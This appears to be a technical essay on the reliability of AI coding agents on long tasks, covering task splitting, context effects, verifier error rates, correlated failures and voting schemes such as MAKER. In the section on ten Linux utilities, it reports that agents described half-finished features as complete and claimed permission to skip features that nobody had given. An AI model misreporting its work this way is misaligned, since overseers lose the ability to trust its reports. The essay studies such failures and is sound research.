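The fit can't show that Hilton's mechanism is right, since Ord's constant hazard fits about as well. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to mathematical programming puzzles, but it treats the curve as a convenient form and doesn't explain how a model's reasoning fails. However, Hilton's mechanism has a very different consequence for splitting tasks than Ord's constant hazard does.

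If a task that an agent completes half the time is cut into four equal pieces, the formula gives each piece an 80% chance of success. Suppose the agent's largest number represents an ability that stays the same in every session. Then the piece with the hardest subtask succeeds 50% of the time, and the other three succeed 90% of the time on average. All four succeed together 50% of the time, the same as before the cut. If the agent instead drew new numbers for each session, all four would succeed together 41% of the time. The agreement between repeated runs suggests that real agents are closer to having a fixed ability.

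Hilton acknowledged that an agent can also fail on subtasks easier than the hardest one, and that a full model would give longer tasks both more subtasks and harder ones. Ord replied that a more natural model would require the agent to pass every subtask in turn, each with its own probability of success. The constant hazard model is then the case where all the probabilities are equal, and Hilton's model is close to the case where one is much lower than the rest. The theatre's migration looks more like the second case, if the code for concurrent writes is as hard as it seems.

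A split can still make the hard part easier if it divides that part and changes the problem, as Khot and colleagues' second split of the letter puzzle did. For the write path, the model could decide in one session how to prevent double bookings, perhaps with a database rule that allows only one row per seat and performance. In the next session, it would only have to write code that handles a rejected booking properly. Splitting the same work by file would leave the whole concurrency problem in one session.

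### Features that predict failure

The time a task takes is a crude guide to its difficulty, even for people. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage. It asks whether Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard as Shannon's.

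Tasks that take people equally long can require very different numbers of actions from an agent. In *Beyond pass@1*, document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. If each call were 98% reliable, all six calls in a six-call task would succeed 89% of the time, but all twenty in a twenty-call task would succeed only 67% of the time.

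*Beyond pass@1* also gives partial credit for the parts of a task that an agent completed. These are the average scores of ten open models, where 1 is full completion.

| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

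Scores on document work hardly fall as tasks get longer. Scores on software work fall much more, but mostly between the shortest tasks, which include fixing a bug in a single function, and the next group, which includes changes across several functions. The drop between those groups is 0.31. The score falls by only another 0.02 for tasks that take people between half an hour and two hours, although these include features that affect many parts of a program, such as adding authentication to several endpoints. This suggests that going from one function to several matters more than the extra time, though the tasks also differ in other ways. The incomplete renaming in Valente's test was also a failure to carry a change through several parts of a program.

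Agents also failed early more often on longer tasks. The share of GLM-4.5 Air runs that failed before finishing the first part of a task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest, and the share for DeepSeek V3 rose from 2% to 11%. *Beyond pass@1* takes this as evidence that agents persist in their errors, but hidden difficulty explains it at least as well, because an agent that hasn't finished the first part has had little chance to build on its mistakes. However, the first part of a long task may itself be longer, which would give the agent more chance to do so.

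A single weak skill can matter more than the task's size. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cites a finding that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures in OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a computer through its screen. For questions about videos, METR found the link between a video's length and difficulty too weak to give a time horizon. According to one reply to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, METR's researchers also rated their longer tasks on 16 properties that they expected to make real work harder, including whether the situation was novel, a resource was limited, or the task required real-time coordination.

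Engineers have good reason to suspect that concurrency, unfamiliar libraries and vague requirements also lower reliability, but none of these measurements isolates their effects. For the migration, the evidence best supports treating the backfill as the easiest part for its length, because converting records between formats resembles the document tasks. It also supports expecting lower reliability on any subtask that has to change several functions consistently. Ranking the write path as the hardest part still relies on a judgement about the effect of concurrency.

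### Length, position and irrelevant text

A model may become less reliable at a subtask of fixed difficulty because of the text around it. The length of the context, irrelevant material, the position of a fact the model needs, and the model's own earlier errors can all interfere. These problems usually get worse together in a long session, so only controlled experiments can separate their effects.

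*You don't need long context* (2026) distinguishes tasks that arrive with a long input from tasks that require many dependent actions. A coding agent's tasks are often the second kind, so most of its context is history that the harness can shorten.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) summarises earlier tests of the individual effects. Accuracy depends on where a fact appears in the input, and it falls when irrelevant sentences surround a problem. It also falls as the input gets longer, even if the added text is only blank space.

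In Serval's own experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, kept a ledger for 400 steps. At each step the model received a record with a short code, two numbers and a random token. It had to write how many records it had seen so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Each step is easy on its own. Serval left the model's answers in its context and scored the parts of each answer separately, over 20 runs.

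The model never got the count wrong, and errors in the sums and codes stayed roughly level. It got worse at recognising duplicates, where the chance of a first error per step rose from about 0.2% in the first 200 steps to 1.1% afterwards. Late in the run, it was no worse at spotting a code from 5 or 40 steps back, but it missed 25% of codes from 150 steps back and 10% of those from 300 steps back. It also began to report new codes as duplicates. Distance, total length and the number of codes to remember all grew together, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

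Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each step. The added text made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, but the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The model's handling of the current record showed no clear change. A list of the codes already seen helped the model recognise duplicates, but it also made the count go wrong in every run, and much sooner. The same text can therefore help with one part of a subtask and harm another, which a single pass-or-fail score would not show.

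A further experiment tested whether a reminder could protect the count over 200 steps.

| Text added before each step | Runs with a wrong count, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None (earlier runs) | 0 |
| Irrelevant block | 15 |
| Irrelevant block and neutral filler | 19 |
| Irrelevant block and the correct count | 0 |

The filler was as long as the reminder, so the extra length can't explain the benefit, although the reminder's wording may have helped as well as the number in it. The test program supplied the correct count, which most real sessions don't have, but some software work has a similar source. In the migration, a script could list the functions that still call the old database, which would be safer than relying on the agent's own tally.

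### The model's own earlier errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail at long tasks even when the tasks require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even if the previous total was wrong.

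All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error less than half the time. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns declined as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation history with answers that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the context. Accuracy dropped further as they added errors to the history. They named this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. This may be because training teaches models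 to continue text plausibly, and more errors are a plausible continuation of a history full of errors.

Much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve this problem. Removing the earlier history reduced it, as did thinking, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong.

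Serval found a simpler way for an error to persist. In 20 runs, he changed one of the model's counts to be ten too high, and the model kept counting from the wrong number every time. When he repeated the correct count before each message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. A single reminder, given after the irrelevant block had disrupted the count, was less reliable: the count never recovered in 5 of the 15 runs that could be analysed. One correction may not be enough when the rest of the history contradicts it.

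### Evidence on current models

These experiments are a weak basis for predicting how a frontier model will behave in late 2026. Serval used an 8-billion-parameter model without thinking, and the newest models that Sinha and colleagues tested were from 2025. Both used artificial tasks, although Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including ALFWorld.

Their own comparisons suggest some of the effects have weakened. In Serval's ledger, a 32-billion-parameter model made errors in recognising duplicates late in a run about 28 times less often than the 8-billion one. Thinking is now common in coding agents, and it removed self-conditioning in the models Sinha and colleagues tried. It also lets a model do far more in a single turn. With thinking, GPT-5 could add up over 2,100 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while large models that answered directly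 could manage no more than six.

Recent work still treats long contexts as a problem. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model reasons reliably in a short context and less well in a long one, and proposes compacting the context to keep the model behaving as it does in a short one. However, it cites studies from 2024 and 2025 for the general claim that reliability falls with length. The best evidence from newer coding agents is the experiment in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, where fresh sessions made faster initial progress than a resumed one. A shorter context could explain that, but so could having to reread the code.

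A team can measure the effect on its own work. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes comparing complete runs with a prediction based on how well the model performs each stage separately. For the migration, the team would start a session at each of the four parts, with correct versions of all the earlier parts in place. If each part succeeded 90% of the time, the predicted success rate for the whole job would be 66%. If complete runs succeeded only 50% of the time, the 16-point gap would have to come from something that happens in a continuous run, such as a long history, inherited mistakes or poor recovery. Rerunning the later parts with the history shortened, or with its errors corrected, would help locate the cause.

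### What a fresh session removes and discards

A fresh session can reduce all four context effects. It starts with a short context, without the old command outputs or the record of earlier mistakes, and its instructions can place the facts it needs prominently. It doesn't remove hidden difficulty, because the model still has to solve the same concurrency problem. If that problem is beyond the model, further attempts will mostly fail too.

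Errors in the files also remain when a new session starts. Suppose the schema mapping wrongly allows two rows for the same seat. A model that starts on the write path in a new session won't have the conversation that led to this mistake, but it will read the faulty table and may treat it as a requirement. If the model wrote down a doubt about the table in the first session, losing that conversation could make the mistake harder to notice.

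Starting a new session also discards the correct history. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the running total exists only in the model's earlier answers, so a new session can't continue unless it is given the total. A coding session also builds up knowledge that may not be in the code, such as which fix the model tried and abandoned, or why it left an odd-looking field alone. How much of this knowledge the new session receives depends on the handover.

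*Beyond pass@1* tested a simple form of note-taking as a remedy and found no benefit. Its agents could save observations to a scratchpad, which the harness then inserted into every prompt. On long tasks, this lowered the scores of the ten models or left them unchanged. Saving notes used up some of the agents' limited steps, and Serval's results suggest that the added text may also have done harm. However, these agents were continuing a session and still had its history. Without notes, a fresh session has only its instructions and the files.

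In the migration, starting a fresh session for the read path probably loses little, since the finished mapping and some sample bookings contain most of the information needed. Starting fresh on the write path could lose more. A session that has just managed to reproduce a double booking has in its context the sequence of requests that caused it, and a team that wants to replace that session should first have it turn the sequence into a test.

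## Checking a subtask and trying again

The result of a subtask may be wrong whether a fresh session or a continuing one does the work. At a split point, the harness can run a verifier on the result before other work builds on it. If the verifier rejects the result, the model tries again from the same starting point. How much this helps depends on how often the verifier accepts a wrong result (false acceptance) and how often it rejects a right one (false rejection).

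### How reliable an accepted result is

Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong result, and b the probability that it refuses a right one. If an attempt is right with probability p, it produces a right result that the verifier accepts with probability p(1 − b), and a wrong result that the verifier accepts with probability (1 − p)a. The verifier therefore accepts an attempt with probability

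s = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The model keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the expected number of attempts is 1/s, and the accepted result is right with probability

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, with a = 10% and b = 5%. Out of 100 attempts, 80 are right, and the verifier accepts 76 of them. It also accepts two of the 20 wrong ones. So 76 of the 78 accepted results, or 97.4%, are right. Getting an accepted result takes 1.28 attempts on average, which is little extra work for the improvement over 80%. But if a job needs twenty such subtasks, all twenty are right only about 59% of the time.

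More attempts can't raise that figure, because the model already gets as many as it needs. The check multiplies the odds that a result is right by (1 − b)/a, which is 9.5 here and raises the odds from 4 to 1 to 38 to 1. If the verifier never accepted a wrong result, all twenty subtasks would eventually come out right even with a model that succeeds one time in five. For all twenty to be right 90% of the time, the verifier's false acceptance rate would have to fall from 10% to 2%, or the model's reliability would have to rise from 80% to 95%.

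Rejecting correct results does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If a verifier rejected half of all correct results, 95.2% of the results it accepted would still be correct, though the model would need 2.4 attempts on average.

This table keeps a at 10% and b at 5% and varies the model's reliability.

| Each attempt is right | Expected attempts | Accepted result is right | Twenty accepted results are all right |
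|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1 | 99.4% | 90% |
| 80% | 1.3 | 97.4% | 59% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 90.5% | 14% |
| 20% | 3.7 | 70.4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 7.0 | 33.3% | practically never |

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for a chain of n steps in which every attempt must pass t checks. With one check, it reduces to the formula above, and the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the share of accepted results that are wrong. Each further check multiplies the odds that an accepted result is right by (1 − b)/a again. In the example, a second check would make 99.7% of accepted results right and raise the chance of getting all twenty subtasks right to 95%.

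The theorem assumes that the checks make mistakes independently, and that a wrong result is equally likely to pass whatever is wrong with it. Running the same test suite twice gives the same outcome, so the second run adds no information.

Zhao and colleagues also tested checking on GPT-6 Astra, using 70 chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each problem depended on the previous answer. When the model solved one problem per call and a model verifier accepted or rejected each answer, all 70 chains were entirely correct. When the model solved a whole chain in one call, 64 were. When it solved one problem per call with the full history in the prompt but no verifier, 65 were. The improvement can't be attributed to the verifier alone, because the calls it checked also received only the earlier answers they needed.

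### What each kind of verifier misses

A programmer can choose among several verifiers, each of which checks something different. The examples in this table are invented mistakes in the theatre's storage migration.

| Verifier | What it checks | A mistake it could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | Whether names and types fit together | Reading a price in pence as a price in pounds, when both are integers |
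| Existing tests | Behaviour that someone thought to test | A double booking, if no test sends two requests at once |
| Tests by the same model | The model's own reading of the task | Dropping a field that the model took to be unused |
| Model reviewer | Whatever it notices in the code or when running it | A misreading of the requirements that it shares with the writer |
| Proof checker | Whether the code satisfies a formal statement | A double booking made by exchanging tickets, if the statement covers only new bookings |
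| Person | Whatever they have the time and knowledge to examine | A rare ordering of two requests, hidden in a long change |

The false acceptance rate of tests can be estimated from two studies. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked coding agents for 69 versions of one program in Python, Rust or Pascal. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor missile by applying geometric conditions to radar points. Twelve attempts did not deliver the required program, and five programs crashed immediately. A set of 200 random test cases eliminated only four of the 52 that ran. The researchers then ran the remaining 48 on a million random cases, and 21 failed at least once. The 200 cases had therefore accepted 21 of the 25 faulty programs that ran, a false acceptance rate of 84%.

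Nearly all of those 21 programs failed on fewer than one in a thousand inputs. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random cases, and a tester would need about 7,000 cases to have a 95% chance of exposing it. Whether such a program counts as wrong depends on what it is for, since a search page could tolerate that failure rate more easily than a payment system.

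In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs that twelve models wrote for 224 programming-contest problems, using three basic tests per problem. These tests rejected 40.8% of the programs. Another 19.0% passed them but failed a much fuller test suite, and the remaining 40.2% passed both. The three tests therefore accepted about 32% of the wrong programs. Correct programs made up 40% of the total and 68% of those that passed the three tests. The share of wrong programs accepted may be a little higher, since the fuller suite could also miss mistakes.

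Three tests did better than 200 here because the mistakes they had to catch were cruder. A test suite's false acceptance rate depends on the mistakes in the code it checks. As models stop making obvious mistakes, the remaining mistakes are probably harder to catch, so a team that measured a = 10% with last year's model should measure it again with this year's.

The compilers in the missile experiment had little effect on the most common mistake, using the wrong circle in a geometric condition. This mistake appeared in Python, Pascal and Rust programs, even though Rust's compiler is unusually strict. The Rust programs did contain fewer kinds of mistakes, which may be due to the compiler or to chance.

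Model reviewers can introduce errors as well as miss them. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared several model-based checks, including self-criticism, criticism by a stronger model, majority voting and debate. One check could cost up to 53 times as much as the unchecked run. More expensive checks were not always more accurate, and some made the results worse. Several of these checks revise the result as well as judging it, so they can replace a right answer with a wrong one. The accept-and-retry formula leaves out this possibility.

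A proof checker hardly ever accepts an invalid proof, but someone still has to write the formal statement correctly, and parts proved separately may not fit together. None of these studies measures how often type checkers, proof checkers or human reviewers accept wrong code. A team's estimate of these rates is a guess until the team has planted some mistakes and counted how many get through.

### Ten utilities built in checked stages

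*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* combined most of these verifiers in one process. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, wrote ten standard Linux utilities from their documentation, without access to the originals. The work had five stages:

- One stage turned the documentation into a checklist of features and a test suite.
- The next produced a design, which a separate critic session reviewed.
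- The third wrote the code one feature at a time, until the tests passed.
- In the fourth, a session with a clean context audited the program against the documentation and sent faults back for repair.
- The last looked for security faults with debuggers and analysis tools, for up to 20 rounds.

A person settled questions that the documentation left open.

The researchers then fuzzed both the finished programs and the latest versions from the public repositories, which means feeding them large amounts of random or mutated input and watching for crashes and hangs. After tracing each failure to its cause, they counted 19 distinct failures in the repository versions and five in the generated versions.

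Three of those five came from existing libraries that the generated programs used for regular expressions and command-line editing. The fourth was a calculator that hung when computing an enormous power, as the original also does. The fifth was an inefficient algorithm the model wrote for ptx, an indexing tool, which took more than ten minutes on a 2.6 MB file without line breaks. The auditing sessions had instructions to look for memory errors, and fuzzing found none in the code the model wrote itself.

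But fuzzing detects only crashes and hangs, so a program can pass by doing less than it should. The generated file-transfer client avoided one of the original's crashes because it never set a locale, and it silently discards non-English letters typed at its prompt. The result is some evidence of robustness, but little evidence that the programs work as their manuals describe.

In its version of less, a program for paging through text, the model had written code to accept eleven command-line options but no code to act on them. The omission went unnoticed through four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The model's version of the build tool make passed more than 20 audits and all the tests that the agents had written, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found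 the gaps by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages. Repairing the tool took about another week.

These failures show that repeated checks can't be assumed to be independent. If each of 20 audits had an independent 50% chance of noticing that make could not build ordinary software, all 20 would miss it about once in a million times. The audits kept finding other faults in make, but they all missed this one because they compared the program with the manual, and nobody had asked for a test that built anything large with it.

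The agents' own reports were also a poor check. Agents reported half-finished features as complete and claimed permission to skip features when nobody had given it.

Some checks also rejected correct work. One audit of grep, which searches text, wrongly reported as a fault that the program accepted a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual allows it. The agent changed the program to satisfy the audit, and the next audit had to reverse the change. The repository's tests sometimes required behaviour that the manual never mentions, so a program written faithfully from the manual could fail them. In these cases, a false rejection led to an extra attempt in which the agent might also change something that had been right.

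### When a retry repeats the failure

The accept-and-retry formula gives every attempt the same chance of success, but METR's repeated runs suggest that some subtasks are harder than others. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that in a test on chained arithmetic, the error rate varied too sharply between steps for a single rate to describe the data.

Suppose the 80% in the example is an average. The model is right 95% of the time on easy subtasks, which make up four out of five, and 20% of the time on hard ones. According to the table, accepted results are right 99.4% of the time on the easy subtasks and 70.4% on the hard ones. With sixteen easy subtasks and four hard ones, all twenty accepted results are right 22% of the time, compared with 59% if every subtask were equally hard.

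When the verifier rejects an attempt, that is therefore evidence that the subtask is hard as well as that the attempt was wrong. In this example, a result that the verifier accepts at the first attempt is right 97% of the time, compared with 89% at the second and 76% at the third, because most of the subtasks still unfinished by then are hard. If a harness records only "passed" and not the number of attempts, its users can't tell which results are less reliable.

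When the model almost always fails a subtask, retrying mostly gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer. One example is a subtask with p = 5%, again with a = 10% and b = 5%.

| Attempts allowed | Right result accepted | Wrong result accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 86% |
| 3 | 12% | 25% | 63% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% | 21% |

If the team allows only one attempt, it will most likely learn that the subtask is in trouble, but if it allows ten, it will most likely receive a wrong result that looks finished. A low limit, perhaps two or three attempts, still lets the team notice the problem. Once the limit is reached, the team should change how the work is divided, what information is supplied, or which model is used, or have a person do the subtask.

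Retries also depend on each other when they share material. An attempt that starts from the files of a failed one may inherit its mistakes. If it also keeps the conversation, it is exposed to the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured. Showing the model which test failed often helps it find the fault, but also lets it write code that passes only that test, so the hint can raise both p and a. Keeping some tests hidden from the model, as Valente did, limits the second effect.

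### Programs that fail together

If one model's attempts are too alike, a team might ask several models and compare their answers. N-version programming used this idea long before language models. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run together, and the majority decides each output. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a thousand, the majority would fail on about three inputs in a million.

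*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the missile-launch program without communicating with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random cases before it ran on a million more. The versions failed together so much more often than chance would predict that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They limited this conclusion to the one program, in a passage Ganssle quotes on his engineering blog. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

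Ron and colleagues collected their 69 programs by deliberately repeating this experiment with five coding agents and 23 models in place of the students. Two or more of the 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Programs written by different companies' models and in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

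Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. But much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. When two members of a group shared the mistake about circles, the wrong answer won the vote.

Nogueira and colleagues compared the improvement from having programs vote with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. With five programs, the actual improvement was 44% of the expected one, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Telling the model to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. Most of the models they tested are well behind today's best, but the results suggest that retrying with a different model is more useful than rewording the prompt for the same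 one.

Outside programming, models' wrong answers can overlap enough to make voting counterproductive. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, so a good verifier could have beaten both. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models shared some wrong answers, which each model gave consistently when asked repeatedly, though the sample was only 46 science questions.

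It is less clear whether better models will make more independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were more accurate. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. Both may be true, because the first result comes mainly from multiple-choice questions and the second from the inputs on which programs fail. The second is more relevant to code, but even the stronger models' failures were far from independent.

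A model reviewer is also less reliable if it shares the writer's misconceptions. It is then most likely to accept the mistakes the writer makes, so an average false acceptance rate measured on other mistakes will be too low. A check is more independent if it relies on something neither model produced. For the theatre's read path, the team can replay recorded requests and compare the new service's answers with the old service's. The old answers are less useful for the write path because they don't show what happens for every possible timing of requests. There, the team could repeatedly send hundreds of simultaneous requests for one seat and count the resulting bookings.

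## How small subtasks should be and how often to check

The theatre's team could run its checks after every edit, after each of the migration's four parts, or only at the end. Frequent checks take time, but if checks are rare, the model may build a lot of work on a mistake. Two mathematical results lead to different recommendations, one to give each model call a single step and the other to check after a longer stretch of work. The best length for that stretch depends on how long a check takes and on the model's error rate.

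### One step per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) argue for the smallest possible subtasks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, gives each step of a job to a separate model call. It repeats the call until one answer leads every other answer by a fixed number of votes, then moves on to the next step. It doesn't count answers that are too long or badly formatted.

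The voting resembles a gambling game in which two players bet one coin per round until one of them is L coins ahead. Suppose a call gives the right answer with probability p and, as the worst case, every wrong call gives the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^L)

Voting raises the odds of a right answer to the power L. If a single call is right 99% of the time, its odds are 99 to 1, and with a lead of four votes they become about 96 million to 1. The probability that a job of s steps succeeds is the probability above raised to the power s. This table applies the formula to a job of 1,048,575 steps and gives the smallest lead that makes the job at least 90% likely to succeed.

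| Each call is right | Lead needed | Average votes per step | Every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 200 | 91% |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 98% |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 99% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy per call, a job of a hundred steps needs a lead of two votes, and a job of a million steps needs a lead of four. But voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If a call is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a required lead of three, and less than 2% of the time with a required lead of ten.

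### Why longer calls make voting expensive

If each call covers m steps instead of one, two answers agree only if they match on every step. A call gets all m steps right with probability p^m. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the main rival is one particular answer with a single mistake, which has probability (1 − p)p^(m−1). The odds between these two answers are still p to 1 − p, so the vote is as reliable as before. But together they make up only p^(m−1) of all answers, and the rest are scattered among other mistakes. Each useful vote therefore takes 1/p^(m−1) calls, which grows exponentially with m.

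If c is the cost of generating one step, the whole job costs about

c × s × L / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

For a million-step job with p = 99% and a 90% target, the formula gives these costs:

| Steps per call | Lead needed | Cost per step, in steps generated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | about 70,000 |

The exponential growth rules out calls of a thousand steps but barely affects calls of ten. Its effect becomes serious once a call is more likely than not to contain a mistake, which at 99% accuracy per step happens at about 70 steps. The formula holds p constant, so it leaves out any loss of accuracy from a longer context.

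### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole list of moves usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

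In MAKER, each call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. It had to return the next move and the new positions, which the harness passed to the next call. To choose a model, the researchers measured several models' error rates on a sample of single steps and entered the results in their cost formula. The cheapest commercial option was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Another model was cheaper per token and a third made fewer errors, but both would have cost more overall.

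With a required lead of three votes, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, using more than three million calls. Voting settled nearly every step within the first few rounds, though one step needed 18. This was a single run, so it shows that the method can work at this scale but gives only a rough idea of how often it would.

Meyerson and colleagues discarded long or badly formatted answers, expecting this to lower the error rate and reduce repeated errors on the same step. The second effect was much more important. About 1 in 1,000 short answers was wrong, compared with about 1 in 10 answers longer than about 700 tokens, but long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. It did reduce the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, that should have happened on at most one or two steps in the whole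 run, but it happened much more often when the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Those answers evidently came from steps that repeatedly confused the model, where a vote is most likely to go wrong.

### Which of MAKER's conditions software meets

The method depends on several features of the puzzle, and the theatre's storage migration has only some of them.

| Condition | Towers of Hanoi | Storage migration |
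|---|---|---|
| Someone can define the steps in advance | Each move is a step | A script can list the functions that call the old database, but not the edits that the concurrency problem will need |
| The method is known | The prompt states it | Only once the schema mapping is fixed, and the mapping is itself a design decision |
| A short description of the current state is enough for the next step | Disk positions and the last move | Sometimes, but an edit may depend on code anywhere in the program |
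| Two right answers are identical | Yes | Rarely, since two correct functions can differ on every line |
| The right answer is more common than any wrong one | Apparently on every step | Plausible for the read path, doubtful for concurrent writes |

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They distinguish execution (carrying out a known plan) from insight (finding the plan), and they tested only execution. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they also had models vote on how to divide the problem, and they call the results promising.

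A team can compare what the code does instead of requiring identical answers. For a function on the read path, it could run every candidate on the same recorded requests and count candidates that return the same bookings as votes for one answer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to check whether two answers are equivalent, although it would make some mistakes. Neither method helps when most candidates contain the same error, like the wrong circle in the missile-launch programs, because the wrong answer would win the vote however large the required lead.

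Another objection is that a few lines of code can solve the Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they chose the puzzle to test models over many steps, not to find its solution. The objection still matters for software because programmers normally write a script for any job with a million similar steps. In the theatre's backfill, a model would write one conversion script, and the risk would be a mistake in that script. Voting on single steps suits the records that a script can't handle. If old bookings contain free-text notes such as "aisle seat, bringing a wheelchair", a model could put each note into one of a few categories. Voting suits this job because the steps are known, the answers are easy to compare, and each note can be read without the others.

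### Checking every k steps

Most software work has some verifier other than agreement between models. Suppose a model makes an error with probability e at each step, and a verifier that makes no mistakes checks the work after every k steps. If the verifier finds an error, the harness restores the last accepted version and the model redoes all k steps. A check takes as long as v steps. If a step takes half a minute and the test suite takes two minutes, v is 4.

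One attempt at k steps costs k + v and is free of errors with probability (1 − e)^k, so the model needs 1/(1 − e)^k attempts on average. Dividing the total by k gives the expected cost of each accepted step:

(k + v) / (k × (1 − e)^k)

A longer interval spreads the price of the check over more steps but makes each attempt more likely to fail. To find the best interval, take the logarithm of the cost, differentiate it with respect to k and set the result to zero. This gives k(k + v) = v/β, where β is −ln(1 − e), which is almost equal to e when errors are rare. The solution, which Zhao and colleagues also derive, is

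k = (√(v² + 4v/β) − v) / 2

With v = 4, the best interval is about 61 steps when e = 0.1%, about 18 when e = 1%, and about 7 when e = 5%. This table shows the work per accepted step at those intervals and at two extremes.

| Error rate per step | Check every step | Every 7 | Every 18 | Every 61 | Every 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.01 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| 1% | 5.05 | 1.69 | 1.46 | 1.97 | 2.84 |
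| 5% | 5.26 | 2.25 | 3.08 | 24 | 176 |

The total work changes little when the checking interval is near the best one. At a 1% error rate, checking every 9 or every 36 steps instead of every 18 adds less than 10%. Intervals that are far too long can add much more work than intervals that are far too short. A team that plans for a 1% error rate when the true rate is 5% will check every 18 steps and do 37% more work than necessary. A team that makes the opposite mistake will check every 7 steps and do 15% more. If the error rate is uncertain, it is therefore safer to check somewhat too often.

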